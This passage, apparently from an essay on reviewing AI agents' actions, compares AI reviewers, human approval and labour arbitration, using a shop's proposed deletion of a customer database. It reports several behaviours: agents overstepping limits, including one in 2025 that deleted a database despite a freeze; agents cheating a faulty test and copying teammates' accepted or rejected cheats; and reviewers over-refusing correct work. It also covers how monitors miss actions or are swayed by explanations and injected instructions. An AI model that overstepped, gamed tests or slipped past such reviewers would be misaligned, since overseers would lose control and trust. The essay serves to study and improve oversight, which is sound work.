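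A limit also has to cover whether the user would personally allow an action, not only whether the task authorises it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment on standing rules that users write themselves, separates the two because they can conflict. Deleting "customers_old" would cut the shop's storage bill, but the shop never meant to lose its customers' records.

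### Evidence the agent did not write

The claim that nothing has read the database for 60 days comes from the agent. When the request reaches Ines, she opens the server's access log and finds that the accounts department's software reads the database once a quarter, most recently 71 days ago. The agent's statement was true, but the database is still in use. She also finds that the only backup is in the same storage account and would be lost with the original.

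Ines can ask the agent why it thinks the database is unused, and she may learn from the answer where to look. But the answer isn't further evidence that the database is unused, just as a supervisor's signed report of what the GPS map shows isn't further evidence that the GPS is right.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI reviewer that Anthropic designed to see the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The reviewer also doesn't see what the commands returned, partly because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic put the explanations and command results back in, the reviewer did worse on a test of overeager actions.

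The drawback is that the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. It would see the command to delete "customers_old" but not the server log. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some facts of its own, such as whether the place the agent is sending code to is public. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with simulated attacks before and after Anthropic improved it, mainly by giving it more information about the agent's surroundings. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

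Reviewers also need evidence that shows what an agent's actions do in combination. An agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder, then make the folder public. Either step could be harmless alone, but together they publish the list. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared two ways of showing participants the same evidence. Some saw a log, while others saw prompts that restated what the user wanted and showed the combined effect of the agent's actions. Those who saw the prompts gave fewer unsafe approvals, showed better understanding and decided faster. The sample was too small to be confident about the difference in approvals, but such prompts are easy to adopt. Ines's prompt could read, "This deletes 200,000 customer records and their only backup."

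### A separate judge

Tom was a poor judge of the deletion because he wanted the bill to fall, and the agent has a similar bias. Trębacz and colleagues write that training an agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval as another obstacle, so Codex gives the decision to a separate agent that has no other task. For much the same reason, Daugherty separated the foreman from the manager who judges the case.

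But a separate reviewer is not necessarily independent. Codex's reviewer is another Codex agent, and Claude Code's is another Claude model. Ghanem cites studies in which models favoured their own output and different models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Even a reviewer from another company may have been trained on much of the same data.

A simple program that checks for a tested backup in a separate account doesn't have a language model's blind spots, but it can't check anything else. Ines and the shop have to decide whether the shop should keep its customers' records, because neither the program nor a second model can.

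### Like actions, and scrutiny that fits the harm

Consistent treatment means judging actions by their effect. An agent can delete a database with a direct command, with a script, or by changing a setting so that the records expire tonight. If a rule stops only the direct command, an agent can easily get around it by accident. Anthropic instructs its AI reviewer to judge what an action does, however it is carried out, so if the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer considers what the script does.

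Earlier approvals are an unreliable guide to what a user has consented to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, the user had approved a similar action once, or had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) without mentioning that this could include overwriting the project's history.

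Past practice can also be wrong. When the shop last retired a database, it cut off access, waited 30 days for complaints, and then deleted it. A wait that short would have missed software that runs once a quarter, so Ines extends it to 100 days for future cases.

She also has more choices than "Allow" and "Deny". She refuses the deletion and has the agent move the database to cheaper storage, which lowers the bill while the accounts department can still read the data.

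Few actions need this much attention. Ghanem would set the level of scrutiny by how harmful an action could be, how reversible, urgent and easy to verify it is, and how exposed it is to attackers. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its business customers were irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude classified the actions with little information about the customers' own systems. It also includes emails to customers, most of which don't need a 40-minute review.

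### AI models as first reviewers

OpenAI's figures show why companies want AI reviewers. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The AI reviewer approved 713 of those and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

Answering 720 prompts at ten seconds each would take a person two hours. In that time, the person could instead spend 40 minutes on each of the three cases that Codex couldn't resolve.

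But the person no longer sees the 713 approvals, and some of them may be wrong. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. In a March test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of this kind. Anthropic said its reviewer was an improvement on having no checks but not a substitute for careful human review of important systems. Its August post still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes.

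An AI reviewer can also go wrong by refusing too much. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, such as good food on a budget. Half the recommendations were correct, and half broke one requirement. For each incorrect one, the model always had a customer review that exposed the mistake. The researchers varied the account of the reasoning behind the recommendation, from none to a long one claiming that someone had verified every requirement. They also varied whether labels showed which restaurant each customer review was about.

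Confident accounts didn't fool the reviewing models, contrary to expectation. The models caught over 99% of the mistakes whatever the account said. However, three of the five became more likely to reject correct work. Without the labels, Qwen3-Next, a Chinese model, rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the longest one. Two Claude models changed much less.

Labelling the customer reviews reduced the problem considerably, but Qwen3-Next's false rejections with the longest account fell only to 65%, which is still far too many. Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the account before a susceptible reviewer sees it. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because it fears they will make the reviewer too lenient. This experiment gives another reason to remove them, since they can also make a reviewer too strict.

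False alarms matter much more when mistakes are rare. On average across the five models, a detailed account cut missed mistakes from 1.4% to zero but raised false rejections from 39% to 60%. Chen and colleagues calculate that if half of all work is flawed, this trade-off is worthwhile only when a missed mistake is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% is flawed and the rates stay the same, a missed mistake has to be about 1,500 times as bad. Losing the shop's customer records might well be that much worse than a false alarm, but renaming a file wouldn't be.

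The experiment covered only 19 tasks and didn't test mistakes that a reviewer must investigate to find. In practice, false alarms may also do little harm, since an agent can often try another approach after a refusal. They do more harm when each one goes to a person, who then learns to assume that alarms are false.

### A rejected cheat can still spread

Even a correct refusal may leave a bad example where other agents can find it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Many could also see a record of their teammates' work.

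| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw the cheat also cheated. Vaid says rejection offered little protection. That seems slightly too strong, because 34% is well below 94%, although the two rates come from different experiments. Still, 34% is about five times the rate among agents working alone.

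The rejected entry still contained code that passed the test, and no agent could pass it honestly. So a reviewer who refuses an action should also consider what other agents will read afterwards. Removing the rejected code from the shared record might help, though Vaid hasn't tested this. Repairing the test would remove the reason to cheat.

Objections also did much less good when they came late. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

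The written rule was also not the only influence on the agents. Telling lone agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat. Daugherty's notes on lax enforcement discuss a similar problem among people, who learn what a company really wants from what it tolerates.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and all involved programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Cheating therefore does not always spread, and a company should test the models it uses.

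### Where the comparison fails

Progressive discipline assumes that a worker remembers a warning and wants to keep the job. Brandwine points out that agents don't fear dismissal or prison as people do. A refusal can redirect an agent for the rest of a session, especially if it comes with a reason. But it doesn't change the underlying model, so the agent may repeat the mistake in the next session unless somebody changes the limits, the instructions or the model. If the shop's agent wrongly deletes something, the shop should tighten the limits on every copy at once. This isn't unfair in the way that punishing a whole shift for one worker's offence would be.

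The volume of requests is also greater than any arbitrator faced. If an agent takes 2,000 actions an hour and needs permission as often as in OpenAI's sample, it will produce 144 requests an hour, or one every 25 seconds. A company with 20 such agents would need a person to answer nearly one request a second.

Some actions do irreversible harm before anyone can hold a hearing. An arbitrator can reinstate a worker with back pay, but nobody can recall a leaked customer list. Pausing an agent does less harm than suspending a worker, because the agent has no wages to lose. Cases are harder when waiting is also dangerous, such as when a computer is sending out stolen data. For these, Ghanem proposes authorising quick, reversible responses in advance, such as disconnecting the computer, and reviewing them afterwards.

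The biggest gap is that people harmed by an agent's action may never find out. A dismissed worker knows he has lost his job, and his union can file a grievance. If Tom's click had deleted the database, a customer might have discovered it two years later, when the shop could find no record of her warranty. She couldn't have appealed a decision she didn't know about. A low number of complaints about an agent is therefore even weaker evidence than a low number of appeals. Somebody like Ines has to represent the customers before the agent acts, and the shop has to check a sample of the actions that nobody reviewed.

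The case for limits and separate reviewers doesn't depend on labour arbitration. Ghanem notes that separating privileges is an old principle of computer security, and that a standard for checking software already requires independence from the software's developers. Arbitration is more useful on what the reviewer should do next, because Daugherty's notes require an active search for evidence and don't count a signature as an inquiry. The parts meant to be fair to the accused, such as the worker's right to a hearing, add much less.

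### Fewer approvals, or limits and a way back

One response to approval fatigue is to ask people about far fewer actions and give them time to investigate. The two-hour comparison above supports this, as does the attention people seem to give to plans. But rules or an AI reviewer must choose which cases to send, and a person can't catch problems in the cases they never see. Reviewers may also lapse when requests are rare, since people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. None of the experiments here compared careful, infrequent approvals with an AI reviewer. Anthropic's testers were answering a stream of prompts, the arrangement Brandwine expects to fail.

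The alternative is to limit what agents can do and make their actions reversible, so that safety doesn't depend on anyone's attention. The company in the 2025 incident recovered its database from a stored copy, even though the agent had ignored the freeze. But a stored copy can't undo a leak or a payment to a thief. Limits can also fail to block a harmful combination of permitted actions, and users switch off limits that annoy them.

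Limits and backups should come first, because the evidence for frequent approvals is poor. Human approval is then worth requiring for the few actions that nobody can undo and that could seriously hurt outsiders. For the shop, that means requiring Ines's approval to delete customer data, and keeping a tested backup in an account the agent can't reach, so the data can be restored if she clicks "Allow" without reading the request.
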